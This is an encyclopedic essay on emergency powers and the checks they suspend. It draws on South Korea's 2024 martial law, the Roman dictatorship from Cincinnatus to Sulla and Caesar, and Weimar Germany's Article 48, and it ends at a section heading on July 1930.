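# Emergency powers and the suspension of checks and balances

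## What emergency powers are and which checks they suspend

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in a crisis, such as a war, an insurrection, an epidemic or a natural disaster. Constitutions normally divide authority among a legislature, an executive and courts, and often between a central government and regions. Each body can block, review or undo some of what the others do, and these powers are called checks. Emergency powers suspend some checks, in principle for a limited time, so that one part of the state (almost always the executive) can act without waiting for the rest. The practice goes back at least to the Roman Republic, and most constitutions in force today provide for it.

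On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the country's first since 1980. The army's chief of staff, General Park An-su, became martial law commander and issued a proclamation that took effect at 11 p.m. Its first point, in the Reuters translation carried by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2024), banned all political activity, "including the activities of the National Assembly, local councils, and political parties". On paper, the Assembly could no longer vote on laws or budgets or impeach an official, elected local councils could no longer act for their areas, and citizens lost the right to assemble and protest. The commander also took control of all media and publishing, and The Korea Times' *Martial law command to establish press office* (2024) reported plans for an office that would replace the government's spokespersons and censor the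 news. Soldiers could arrest and search people without a judge's warrant.

The one check that remained was Article 77 of the South Korean constitution, which requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demands it. A military order cannot override the constitution. *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*, an account from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that soldiers broke a window to get into the Assembly's main building. Even so, 190 of the 300 members reached the chamber, and by about 1 a.m. all 190 had voted to demand an end to martial law.

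### The legal vocabulary

A state of emergency is a declared legal condition in which a government may use powers it normally lacks. Martial law is a state of emergency in which the army takes over civilian functions. Alivizatos, Bílková and other members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, write in *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (2020) that a state of emergency must be temporary and that a government should declare one only if its ordinary powers are not enough. Most states already have statutes on epidemics, for instance, and some of these let a health ministry order quarantines without a declared emergency.

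An emergency decree is a rule with the force of law that the executive makes without a prior vote of the legislature. Denmark's constitution lets the King issue "provisional laws" in an emergency when parliament cannot assemble, and Iceland's has a similar clause for cases of "urgency". *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) points out that neither text defines the word that triggers the power. Decrees do not always require a declared emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) concludes that many governments treat emergency decrees and states of emergency as substitutes.

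Derogation is the formal, limited suspension of certain rights in an emergency, under a constitution or treaty that allows it. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may derogate only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must also notify the other parties to the treaty. Derogation is a more serious step than an ordinary limit on a right. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights already permits detention to stop the spread of infectious disease, so a European government can impose some quarantines without derogating. Both treaties forbid derogation from the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment. They also forbid derogation from the right to life, though the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war.

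A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Alivizatos and colleagues recommend such clauses for emergency decrees and say that no decree should outlast the emergency unless the legislature confirms it.

### The case for emergency powers

Checks take time, which is scarce in some crises. If an outbreak doubles every three days and a legislature takes ten days to pass a bill, the outbreak will be about ten times larger by the time the bill passes. A single minister can act the same day, with less need to consult or build a majority. Government departments and agencies also tend to have the relevant expertise, and one authority may have to move doctors, equipment or troops between regions that would each prefer to keep their own.

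Secrecy is a further reason, because a parliament that debates a military operation or a raid on a terrorist cell in open session warns its targets. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed United States constitution in the 1780s, argued that placing executive power in one person allows for secrecy and speed. He also argued that because the dangers to a nation are infinitely varied, it is unwise to put constitutional limits on the power that must meet them.

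The most persuasive argument for emergency rules, which does not depend on Hamilton's conclusion, is that a government that believes the state is about to fall will probably act whether or not the law permits it. Without such rules, the government improvises, and nobody has settled in advance when it must stop. Rules written in calm times can at least set a time limit and name a reviewer. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) provides some evidence for this side. It found that countries without emergency rules in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them, usually on the basis of ordinary statutes. The comparison is descriptive, and the two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but one would not expect this pattern if emergency clauses mainly tempted governments to use them.

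The need for speed is a reason to act before the legislature votes, but not to prevent it from voting a week later. Alivizatos and colleagues accept that concentrated power is faster, and propose that governments put every emergency ordinance before parliament within a fixed number of days, with parliament free to reject single provisions. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with review, though a small committee can sometimes review secret measures in private. Censorship is the hardest of the three to justify in an epidemic, when officials themselves are unsure what works. Sweden and the Netherlands chose quite different containment strategies from other European governments in 2020, and the public needed to hear experts disagree to judge any of these strategies.

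### How common the rules and the declarations are

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, counts 171 countries with such provisions by 2013. France was the first modern nation state to adopt them, in 1795, and Spain and then much of Latin America followed its example. Only seventeen countries have ever dropped their provisions, often because the whole constitution fell, and all but Austria, which abolished its 1934 rules, later restored them.

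Governments use these powers often. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. (The introduction to the same book, *State of Emergency*, gives 2019 as the end of this period, but the chapter and both articles on declarations by the same researchers give 2014.) By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared an emergency over COVID-19.

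The count of constitutions covers only constitutional text, so it misses emergency powers granted by statute. France's *état d'urgence*, one of the best-known emergency regimes in Europe, rests on an act of parliament. The length of a constitution's emergency provisions is a poor guide to what a government can do, because a country whose constitution barely mentions emergencies may have sweeping statutes.

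### Five questions to ask of any system

Emergency systems vary widely, but five questions apply to each: who declares the emergency, who holds the powers, what they may do, how the emergency ends, and who reviews it. The grounds for a declaration are part of the first question, because a vague ground leaves the decision to whoever declares the emergency. The average emergency constitution listed about one ground in 1950 and 1.7 in 2011, and the share that mention disasters rose from 7 percent in 1950 to 38 percent in 2017.

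Bjørnskov and Voigt track several other features over time. The percentages in different rows are based on somewhat different groups of constitutions, so the table is better for seeing trends than for comparing features.

| Question | Feature | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Head of state may declare | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
| Who declares | Another body must approve | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
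| What they may do | Government may suspend rights | 70% (1950) | 69% (2017) |
| What they may do | Some rights are beyond suspension | 5% (1979) | 26% (2010) |
| How it ends | Set term, with legislative approval for extension | 19% (1979) | 36% (2017) |
| Who reviews | Nobody may dissolve the legislature | 4% (1979) | 15% (2017) |

The safeguards were once uncommon and have spread, but about two thirds of constitutions still lack a fixed term for emergency powers that only the legislature can extend. No comparable data exist on who holds the powers. It is usually the head of the executive, but the French *état de siège*, or state of siege, gives the army wide authority.

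Data on court review are also missing, and legal traditions differ on who monitors emergency powers and when. In the French tradition, the legislature does most of the monitoring and can do it during the emergency. The English tradition of martial law leaves monitoring to the ordinary courts, which generally rule after the emergency is over. A ruling at that point can compensate a detainee or deter the next government, but it comes too late to free the detainee during the emergency.

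Declaring an emergency requires a finding that a danger exists and that ordinary law cannot meet it, and the evidence is often in the executive's own files. If the executive also gains powers from the declaration, it has a reason to declare an emergency in doubtful cases, which an outside body does not. Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2021 article cites their earlier finding that governments declared emergencies more often where the constitution made it easier, as one would expect if incentives play a part.

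The rise in declarations by heads of state is somewhat less of a problem than it appears, because in many parliamentary systems the head of state is ceremonial and gains little. Separating the two roles also has real drawbacks, since parliament may be out of session or under attack, and its members may know less than ministers do. Alivizatos and colleagues would prefer parliament to declare the emergency, or at least to approve the declaration before it takes effect. In especially urgent cases, they would let the executive's declaration take effect at once, provided it goes to parliament immediately and parliament can repeal it.

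That arrangement works only if parliament can meet. In March 2020 Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people. Four days later it declared a state of emergency, arguing that the ban prevented parliament from sitting. The constitution required parliament to confirm the declaration, but parliament did not do so. Mauritius suspended its national assembly, and Thailand's government rejected its parliament's request for an extraordinary session. Courts can also become unavailable. In Bangladesh and Nigeria, courts closed during the pandemic, so nobody could challenge the government's measures before a judge.

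### Three ways emergency powers fail

A government can declare an emergency without need, continue one after the need has passed, or use temporary power to make permanent changes. Preventing each of these requires different safeguards, and a system may guard well against one but not another.

South Korea in 2024 is a clear case of a leader declaring an emergency without need. President Yoon cited budget cuts and 22 impeachment motions since he took office, and spoke of eradicating pro-North Korean forces. A commentary on I-CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, observed that the country was not at war, in armed conflict or facing internal unrest, and that the government and the courts were working. Much of what Yoon complained about was an opposition majority using the checks the constitution gave it. The safeguard that matters against such a declaration is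 a body that can cancel it within hours.

It is harder to recognise when an emergency has gone on too long, because a danger seldom ends on a particular day. Bolivia's president, Rodrigo Paz, imposed a state of emergency on 20 June 2026 with parliament's approval. It was in its fifth month when Fritze (2026) examined it in *Zu viel Militär, zu wenig Kontrolle*, on a German international law blog. A law dated twelve days before the declaration had changed the rules on duration, so Paz did not need an extension until 17 September and could then get one of 90 days. Five months do not prove that the need has gone, since some wars last for years. But the longer an emergency runs, the weaker the claim that ordinary law could not have been adapted to deal with it. For this reason, Alivizatos and colleagues would treat any declaration without a fixed term as unlawful, including one that is to last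 "until the danger is over".

Even an emergency that was justified at the start can lead to permanent change. Rafael Trujillo had only recently become president of the Dominican Republic when a hurricane struck in 1930. He used it to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, which helped him secure decades of autocratic rule. Turkey faced a coup attempt in July 2016. *State of Emergency* recounts that, under the state of emergency that followed, President Erdoğan detained thousands of people without trial, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and obtained a constitutional change that enlarged the powers of his own office. The German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished commissarial dictatorship, which defends the existing constitution, from sovereign dictatorship, which replaces it. Most cases are less extreme, and governments give back only some of the powers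 they gained, a tendency known as the ratchet effect.

A sunset clause offers little protection against lasting changes made under emergency powers. It ends the power to dismiss officials but does not reinstate those already dismissed, and constitutional amendments made during the emergency stay in force after it ends. Some constitutions, including those of Spain and Estonia, therefore forbid amendments during an emergency.

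## The Roman dictatorship, from a six-month office to Caesar

The Roman Republic, which by tradition began in 509 BC, sometimes gave one man exceptional power in a crisis and expected him to hand it back within months. Romans called him a dictator, then the title of a lawful office. Rome used the office at least 85 times in three centuries, according to Fulcrum's *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, and almost every holder resigned when he had finished. Later writers on emergency powers have often returned to it, including Carl Schmitt and the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, who saw it as a model for modern constitutions.

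In ordinary years, many officials shared power in Rome. Two consuls, elected by the citizens for one year, led the government and the armies, and each could block the other. The Senate, a council of mostly former officials, advised them and controlled the treasury. The tribunes protected the plebeians (the citizens outside the old patrician families), and any one tribune could veto an official's act. A citizen condemned to death by an official could appeal to the people, a right called *provocatio*.

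### How Rome appointed a dictator

The Senate usually began the process by advising a consul to name a dictator when senators thought the serving officials could not meet a danger. They often told him whom they wanted, but their advice did not bind him. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost a naval battle, to name a dictator, and he chose a low-born subordinate, Marcus Claudius Glicia. The outcry forced Glicia to resign almost at once.

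The consul named another man dictator, at night, and did not need his colleague's consent. An assembly then confirmed the new dictator's *imperium*, his right to command. The dictator chose a deputy, the master of the horse, who could lead an army or hold the city in his absence. Twenty-four attendants with rods and axes walked before him, twice as many as a consul had. According to Plutarch, an old law required a dictator to ask permission before riding a horse on campaign, perhaps to show that he still depended on the people.

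Every appointment had a stated task, the *causa*. The most common early one was *rei gerundae causa*, roughly "for getting the thing done", which usually meant fighting a particular war. Others were to put down sedition or to hold elections while both consuls were away. Some tasks were purely religious. Livy's *The History of Rome* describes an epidemic in the 360s BC when older citizens remembered that a dictator had once ended a pestilence by hammering a nail into a temple wall. The Senate ordered the appointment of a dictator to do the same, and the consuls chose Lucius Manlius. He then tried to raise an army for a war against a neighbouring people. The tribunes opposed him, he resigned before he could take the field, and a prosecutor charged him the following year.

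In the usual account, a dictator served at most six months and was expected to resign sooner if he finished his task sooner. Mark Wilson, whose *Dictator* (2021) is the most thorough modern history of the office, doubts that the six-month limit was a general rule. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s review of *Dictator* (2022), he argues that the first dictators may have had such a limit, but some later ones stayed longer, and that Sulla, who revived the office in 82 BC, would hardly have risked breaking a rule that could invalidate everything he did. The argument from Sulla is rather weak, because a new law set his term and could have overridden an older one. The dictators who stayed longer are better evidence. Wilson thinks the task determined the term, and in 66 cases only one dictator, presumably Manlius, tried to stay beyond his mandate.

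### Which checks remained

A consul who declared an emergency by naming a dictator gained a superior, not more power, so he had a reason to wait until the danger was plain. This protected Rome against needless dictatorships, but it also meant that a stubborn consul could leave the city without a dictator when it needed one.

The dictator held his powers alone, but most modern historians think that the other officials stayed in office under his orders. The Greek historian Polybius, in a passage reprinted in NovoScriptorium's *Extreme conditions impose extreme measures* (2020), wrote that all of them except the tribunes ceased to hold office when a dictator took over. But in 217 BC a dictator took command of a consul's army and then sent the same consul to command a fleet.

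A dictator had almost unlimited authority within his task, but he needed the Senate to add a second task or to approve any money he drew from the treasury. A dictator whom a consul had named to hold an election could not go to war on his own authority. He largely decided when the emergency ended, because a dictatorship normally ended when the dictator resigned. Priests could force him out early if they found a fault in the religious signs at his appointment.

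Historians disagree most about whether a dictator's actions were subject to appeal or veto. The political theorist Andreas Kalyvas, in *Dictatorship*, writes that an appointment could suspend both the right of appeal and the tribunes' veto. Some of Livy's stories support him. In Livy's account of 439 BC, a consul asked for a dictator because the moment required a man "free to act, unshackled by the laws", meaning the laws on appeal. But Polybius wrote that the tribunes kept their power under a dictator, and Plutarch, in *Life of Fabius Maximus, 9*, called theirs the only office that did. Other ancient accounts mention tribunes who threatened to veto elections that a dictator was holding.

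One dispute tested whether the people could overrule a dictator, but did not settle the question. In about 325 BC the dictator Lucius Papirius Cursor left his army with orders not to fight. His master of the horse, Quintus Fabius Rullianus, fought anyway and won. In Livy's account, Papirius called for the rods and axes to execute his deputy, and Fabius escaped to Rome. Fabius's father appealed to the people, who, in Livy's version, he said had "more power and authority than your Dictatorship". Papirius argued his case before the assembly and in the end spared Fabius. But he presented this as a favour to the people and the tribunes, who had begged him for it, and never admitted that they could have overruled him.

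It seems safe to conclude that tribunes stayed in office and could put heavy political pressure on a dictator, but the legal force of a veto or an appeal against him remained uncertain. The Romans themselves may never have agreed on it. It is also unclear whether a former dictator could be prosecuted for his acts in office. Many authorities hold that he could not, but Manlius faced a charge, and the surviving text of a Roman law on extortion seems to include dictators among the officials liable after their term.

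### Cincinnatus and the trouble with Livy

The best-known dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, whom tradition places in 458 BC. An enemy force had surrounded a consul and his army in their camp, and the other consul did not seem equal to the danger, so the Romans turned to Cincinnatus. Livy describes a deputation from the Senate finding him at work on his four-acre farm, either ploughing or digging a ditch, and asking him to put on his toga to hear its message. He rescued the army, celebrated a triumph, and resigned on the sixteenth day, though he could have held power for six months.

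Admirers of the story tend to leave out Livy's remark that Cincinnatus would have resigned even sooner had he not stayed for the trial of Marcus Volscius, whose testimony had earlier driven Cincinnatus's son into exile. The tribunes had been obstructing the trial, but fear of the dictator stopped them. The court convicted Volscius, and he too went into exile. The trial had nothing to do with the trapped army. Even in the most flattering story about the office, then, a dictator's mere presence disabled a check in a case where he had a personal interest.

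The story of Cincinnatus may be entirely fictional. Livy wrote more than 400 years after the supposed events, and he called everything before the Gauls captured Rome (in about 390 BC) "matters involved in obscurity", partly because most of the early records had burned. He could not establish who the first dictator was. The story is good evidence of how later Romans thought a dictator should behave, but weak evidence of how one behaved in the fifth century BC.

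### Fabius and Minucius, 217 BC

The evidence for the dictatorship of Quintus Fabius Maximus is much better. Polybius wrote about it within about seventy years, and an inscription from Augustus's reign confirms the main events. Key to Umbria's *Verrucosus' Extraordinary Career* collects and compares these texts.

In June 217 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene and killed one of the two consuls. The other, Servilius, was far away, and Hannibal's forces made it hard to get a message to him. With no consul available to name a dictator, the people voted Fabius into the office, which they had never done before. Polybius and Livy report that the people also chose his deputy, the master of the horse Marcus Minucius Rufus, but Plutarch says Fabius chose him. Wilson finds the popular vote at least a plausible explanation of why Fabius had a deputy who disagreed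 with his whole strategy.

Fabius refused to fight a major battle. He followed Hannibal at a distance, harassed him in skirmishes and ordered farmers in Hannibal's path to burn their crops. Hannibal meanwhile plundered some of the best farmland in Italy, and Minucius told the soldiers that they had come as spectators to watch their allies suffer. When Fabius went to Rome on religious business, Minucius attacked. Livy reports that one account put the losses at 6,000 Carthaginians and 5,000 Romans, and that Minucius wrote home claiming a great victory.

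A tribune, Marcus Metilius, now accused Fabius of dragging out the war to stay in power. He said he would have proposed removing the dictator if he had thought the people would agree. Instead he proposed a law to give Minucius equal authority, and the assembly passed it. Polybius concluded that Rome had two dictators in the same field for the first time in its history. Livy and Plutarch describe Minucius only as a deputy with equal power. A statue base on which Minucius calls himself dictator gives some support to Polybius's account, though it could conceivably date from an earlier appointment.

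Minucius suggested that they command the whole army on alternate days, but Fabius divided it instead. Minucius soon led his half into a trap, and Fabius marched out to save him. In Livy's account, Minucius then called Fabius "Father" and put himself back under Fabius's command, in a speech that Livy probably invented.

These events show that a dictator was subject to new legislation while he held office, and that a tribune could propose it. They also complicate the case for strong checks in wartime, because the assembly nearly lost half an army by using one. The surviving accounts favour Fabius with the benefit of hindsight, but citizens who had watched Hannibal burn Campania for a summer had reasonable grounds to ask whether the strategy was working.

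Fabius gave up his command in December. Livy says that his "six-month command" was coming to an end, and the later historian Appian states that six months was the legal limit. Wilson argues that nobody would have set a fixed limit on a commander's term when the war was going so badly, and that Fabius left because the fighting season was over and consuls could watch Hannibal in his winter camp. Wilson's reading fits the military situation, but Livy's phrase is hard to explain if no Roman had heard of a six-month term.

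### Why the office lapsed and what replaced it

The last dictator of the old kind, Gaius Servilius Geminus, held office in 202 BC. The dictator's role had already narrowed by then. After 216 BC, every dictator on the surviving lists had the job of holding elections, sometimes along with religious games.

Rome's wars now took place in Spain, Greece or Africa and lasted for years, so a short command was of little use. The Senate began to extend the commands of consuls and praetors (the officials ranking below consuls) beyond their year in office. Like dictators, these promagistrates each had a single assigned task, but several could serve at once and they did not have to resign as soon as possible. They also left at least one consul free to stay in Rome and run the elections.

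The Senate's preferences also mattered. Wilson argues that leading families had become reluctant to trust one man with the most serious tasks and preferred to act together. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, gives more weight to consuls spending more time in the city. A lack of danger does not explain the change, since apparently nobody called for a dictator even when Spartacus led a slave revolt through Italy in the 70s BC.

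The Senate came to respond to violence inside Rome with a decree instead of a dictator. In 133 BC it wanted the consul to use force against the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus. The consul refused, and a group of senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death. In 121 BC the Senate moved against his brother Gaius by passing a decree that urged the consul, Lucius Opimius, to see that the state came to no harm. Historians call it the *senatus consultum ultimum*, or final decree. Opimius raised an armed force and attacked. Gaius Gracchus died, and ancient writers put the number of his supporters killed at about 3,000. A court tried Opimius the next year for executing citizens without trial and acquitted him.

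The final decree was quicker to use than the dictatorship, but it lacked most of the older office's limits. It gave extra authority to the consul already involved in the quarrel rather than to an outsider. It set no time limit and defined no task beyond the safety of the state. Its legal basis was also doubtful, because a decree of the Senate was formally only advice and could not repeal the laws that protected citizens from execution without trial. A consul who relied on it therefore risked being condemned by a later court or assembly.

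Cicero took that risk in 63 BC. As consul he uncovered a plot by the senator Catiline to seize power, and the Senate passed the final decree. In December his men arrested five leading conspirators in the city. Julius Caesar proposed imprisoning them for life, but the Senate voted for death, and Cicero had all five strangled that evening without a trial. Many Romans hailed him as the saviour of the state. Five years later a hostile tribune, Publius Clodius, carried a law to banish anyone who had put a citizen to death without a trial, and Cicero fled into exile. The assembly recalled him in 57 BC. The assembly could therefore review a consul's emergency actions, but it did so too late to save the five prisoners, and its decision depended on which faction controlled it that year.

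### Sulla and Caesar

Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the dictatorship after winning a civil war. Both consuls of 82 BC were dead, so no one could name a dictator in the usual way. Vervaet (2004), in *The lex Valeria and Sulla's Empowerment as Dictator (82-79 BCE)*, reconstructs what happened that November. The patrician senators chose Lucius Valerius Flaccus as *interrex*, a temporary official who normally organised elections when there were no consuls. Flaccus then passed a law, the *lex Valeria*, ordering himself to appoint Sulla dictator. Sulla, whose army had just taken Rome, had suggested the idea to him in a letter.

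Sulla wanted the job and controlled the nomination, which had once been made by a consul with nothing to gain and was now a formality. Earlier dictators had dealt with a specific problem so that normal government could resume, but Sulla's task was "to write laws and reconstitute the state", which meant changing normal government itself. The law also dropped any fixed term and let him continue until he had finished. It approved all his past acts and allowed him to execute citizens without trial and make laws without an assembly.

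Sulla used these powers to double the Senate to about 600 members and to weaken the tribunes. Tribunes kept a veto, but they now needed the Senate's approval to propose laws, and a man who had served as tribune could hold no higher office. Sulla then resigned. Scholars date his resignation anywhere from the middle of 81 BC to the summer of 79 BC, so the dictatorship lasted between about eight months and a little under three years (Vervaet 2018, *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of his Dictatorship*).

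Wilson treats Sulla more kindly than most historians do. He points out that the proscriptions, the published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, mostly date from before the dictatorship, when Sulla was a victorious general with a proconsul's command. He also stresses that Sulla resigned when he thought his work was complete, as the old dictators had. This is a fair point about Sulla's intentions. But the *lex Valeria* gave the earlier killings legal approval, and his resignation did not restore the tribunes' powers, which they recovered only in 70 BC through ordinary legislation.

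Caesar first became dictator in 49 BC, after he had invaded Italy and both consuls had fled with his rival Pompey. A praetor, Marcus Lepidus, obtained a law that let him name Caesar dictator. Caesar held elections, won a consulship for the next year and resigned after eleven days. Each of his later terms was longer than the one before.

| Dictatorship | Began | Term granted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
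| Sulla | November 82 BC | Until he had finished his task | Resigned, 81 to 79 BC |
| Caesar, first | 49 BC | To hold elections | Resigned after 11 days |
| Caesar, second | October 48 BC | About one year | Later grants replaced it |
| Caesar, third | 46 BC | Ten years | A perpetual grant replaced it |
| Caesar, fourth | January or February 44 BC | Perpetual | Assassination, 15 March 44 BC |

Caesar removed the expectation that a dictator would leave office. He governed an empire as dictator, often while he was also consul, and historians frequently cannot tell which office he was acting under. The tribunes offered little resistance. When two of them offended him early in 44 BC, he had them removed from office.

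Wilson cautions that *perpetuus* meant "continuing without interruption" and need not have meant "for life". Caesar might one day have resigned in favour of an heir. The practical difference seems small. Earlier dictators had also decided for themselves when to resign, but each had a task, and everyone could see when he had completed it. Caesar had no such task, so nobody could say when his dictatorship should end. After his assassination Mark Antony, who had been his master of the horse, carried a law that abolished the dictatorship for good.

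### The quarrel over the lesson

Machiavelli, writing in the 1510s, defended the dictatorship in his *Discourses* (book I, chapter 34) as a remedy for the slowness of a republic. He argued that a state without a lawful way to act fast must either fall or break its own laws, and that once leaders have broken the laws for a good purpose, others will do so for a bad one. In his view, a dictator appointed by the normal procedure "always did good to the city". Such a dictator had a short term and a particular danger to deal with, and he could not abolish the Senate, the assemblies or the existing laws. Machiavelli argued that Rome was enslaved because some citizens had held command for too long, not because of the title of dictator, as critics had claimed. If that title had not existed, those citizens would have taken another.

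Rousseau reached a similar view in *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that laws are too rigid to cover every situation, and that a state in mortal danger may have to appoint a chief who can suspend them for a while but cannot make new ones. He wanted a very short term that nobody could extend, because a crisis soon either destroys the state or passes, and a dictatorship that continues after that becomes tyrannical or useless. He thought that the late Republic had used the office too little. In his opinion, a dictator could have dealt with Catiline lawfully, whereas Cicero had to exceed his powers and deserved his exile as a lawbreaker. But as Kalyvas points out, Rousseau never explained who in his ideal republic would declare the emergency and choose the dictator.

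Others were less comfortable with the Roman example. Spinoza objected that a dictator's power is essentially a king's, and that even a brief monarchy is a risk to a republic. He proposed giving emergency power to a permanent council too large for its members to conspire. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, saw little difference between a dictator and an absolute king except the time limit, since no one could annul what a dictator did while in office.

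Kalyvas traces this suspicion back to antiquity, drawing on Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian of the first century BC who presented the dictatorship as an invention of the patricians against poor citizens protesting over debt. The dictator could punish without appeal, so the threat of appointing one was often enough to subdue them. An earlier article by Kalyvas, *The Tyranny of Dictatorship* (2007), traces how Dionysius and Appian came to describe the office as "temporary tyranny by consent" and the tyrant as a "permanent dictator". On this view, Sulla and Caesar made full use of the tyrannical power the office had held from the beginning, rather than corrupting a healthy institution.

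Wilson's history counts against part of this. Dionysius and Appian both wrote after Sulla, and may have based much of their picture of the early office on him. Wilson finds that in most stories of early civil conflict, dictators acted as arbitrators who promoted reforms and punished the leaders of a revolt but spared their followers. These stories come from equally late writers, however, so his evidence has the same weakness. The class origins of the dictatorship probably cannot be recovered. The pattern of resignations is much better attested, at least for the third century BC, and is hard to reconcile with an office that was tyrannical in practice.

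Yet Wilson also undermines Machiavelli and Rousseau, who both put great trust in legal limits, above all the short term. If Wilson is right, no statute imposed those limits. As Díaz Fernández summarises him, the office worked because it was needed, because the Senate and people trusted the consul to choose well, and because everyone trusted the dictator to leave. Custom and the dictator's isolation enforced this. He normally had no army loyal to him personally, and he would soon be an ordinary senator again among men he had commanded.

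By Sulla's time those conditions no longer held. Long overseas commands had produced soldiers who looked to their general for pay and land, and no living Roman had seen a dictator resign, because Rome had not had one for 120 years. Machiavelli was therefore largely right about prolonged command, although promagistrates held the commands that did the damage. Kalyvas is right that the office's powers were close to a tyrant's and that very little in its legal design would stop a holder who refused to leave.

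The career of Augustus, Caesar's heir, supports Machiavelli's claim that the title of dictator mattered little. In 22 BC, during a food shortage, Romans begged him to become dictator. He refused, but ruled for another 35 years through other powers.

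## Article 48 and the end of the Weimar Republic

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, lasted from 1919 to 1933. Article 48 of its constitution let the president act without parliament's prior consent when public order was in danger. The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used it during the revolts and hyperinflation of the early 1920s. Under his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, decrees based on the article largely replaced ordinary legislation. In 1933 Adolf Hitler's government used it to suspend civil liberties throughout Germany, and the suspension lasted until the regime fell in 1945.

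The article's direct ancestor was the state of siege, which France and Prussia developed in the nineteenth century, rather than the Roman dictatorship.

### The state of siege

Under a French law of 1791, a state of siege gave the commander of a besieged fortress town the powers that normally belonged to civilian officials. *Usages et abus de l'état de siège en France* describes how changes in the law gradually extended the idea to internal enemies, until a government could declare a state of siege in a city that nobody was besieging. The French called this version "political" or "fictitious", and a law of August 1849 consolidated it.

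Under France's 1849 law, the National Assembly declared the state of siege, and the president could do so only when the Assembly was not in session. The army then took over policing and could search homes by day or night, collect weapons, and ban publications and meetings. The Assembly's control over the declaration was the main safeguard, and it failed within three years. In December 1851 the president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, dissolved the Assembly and put Paris under a state of siege by his own decree. He became emperor a year later. Launay and Opillard (2025), in *L'état de siège sur le territoire métropolitain français*, write that such misuse long led French republicans to condemn the state of siege as reactionary and hostile to liberty.

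Prussia's law of June 1851 resembled the French one but left out the assembly's role. In a revolt, the king's ministers declared the state of siege and army commanders took over executive power. The authorities could suspend the constitutional articles on personal liberty, the home, the press and public meetings. They had to account to parliament afterwards, but parliament had no right to end the measures. The constitution of the German Empire, founded in 1871, let the emperor apply the Prussian rules anywhere in the country until a national law replaced them. The legislature never passed such a law. The emperor invoked this power on 31 July 1914, and army commanders controlled the press and much else in civilian life until November 1918.

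### What Article 48 allowed

Article 48 improved on the Prussian law by putting an elected president in charge instead of the generals and letting parliament cancel his measures. *The Weimar Constitution*, in the online collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), is an abridged English translation of the constitution.

Under the first paragraph of Article 48, if one of Germany's federal states failed in its duties under the constitution or national law, the president could use the armed forces to compel it to fulfil them. Ebert sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia in the autumn of 1923, after Communists joined their governments.

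The second paragraph of Article 48, which presidents used far more than the first, applied when public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered". The president could then take the measures necessary to restore them, with the army's help if needed. He could also temporarily suspend, in whole or in part, seven rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of post and telephone, free expression, peaceful assembly, freedom of association, and property.

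The third paragraph required the president to tell the Reichstag, the elected lower house, about every measure without delay. He had to withdraw a measure if a simple majority demanded it. This was close to what lawyers now call a legislative veto, a legislature's power to cancel an executive act by its own vote.

The fourth paragraph of Article 48 let state governments take temporary measures when delay was dangerous. Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, the index to the Reichstag's debates of 1928 to 1930, lists examples, including four bans that Hamburg's government imposed on the same Communist newspaper between October 1928 and February 1930. Most of the bans lasted two weeks or less.

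The fifth paragraph of Article 48 left the details to a later national law. As in the Empire, the legislature never passed one. According to the same index, the Reichstag adopted a resolution asking for the law while debating the 1930 budget.

Two other articles limited the president. Article 50 required the chancellor or a minister to countersign every presidential order, and Article 54 required the chancellor to resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence. A president therefore needed a willing chancellor whom the Reichstag would at least tolerate.

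One weakness of Article 48 was that the president both decided whether public order was in danger and held the powers that followed. In Rome, a consul who named a dictator placed himself under that dictator's authority. The German president also did not have to declare a state of emergency, and his measures had no time limit. A decree of March 1921 that set up special courts remained in force until August 1928, when Hindenburg repealed it together with three decrees from 1923 and 1924 on borrowing, health insurance and taxes.

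Article 48 concerned public order and mentioned "measures", not laws. Ebert's governments nevertheless used it to make economic rules during the inflation, and most constitutional lawyers came to accept that the president could issue emergency decrees with the force of law.

Historians usually say that Ebert used the article 136 times. The document collection *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 1992) gives that number for 1919 to 1923, while other accounts give it for his whole term, which ended with his death in 1925. If Morsey's dates are right, the full total was slightly higher, because Ebert issued the tax decree that Hindenburg repealed in 1928 in November 1924.

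Ebert was less like Hindenburg than the number suggests. He acted in agreement with the government and generally with parliament's support, and the Reichstag went on legislating. In the same years it passed six enabling acts, which let the government legislate in its place. The Republic survived 1923 partly because its government could act quickly. Morsey adds that the decrees and enabling acts accustomed Germans to a Reichstag that was bypassed or gave up its own role.

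### July 1930: how dissolution defeated the veto

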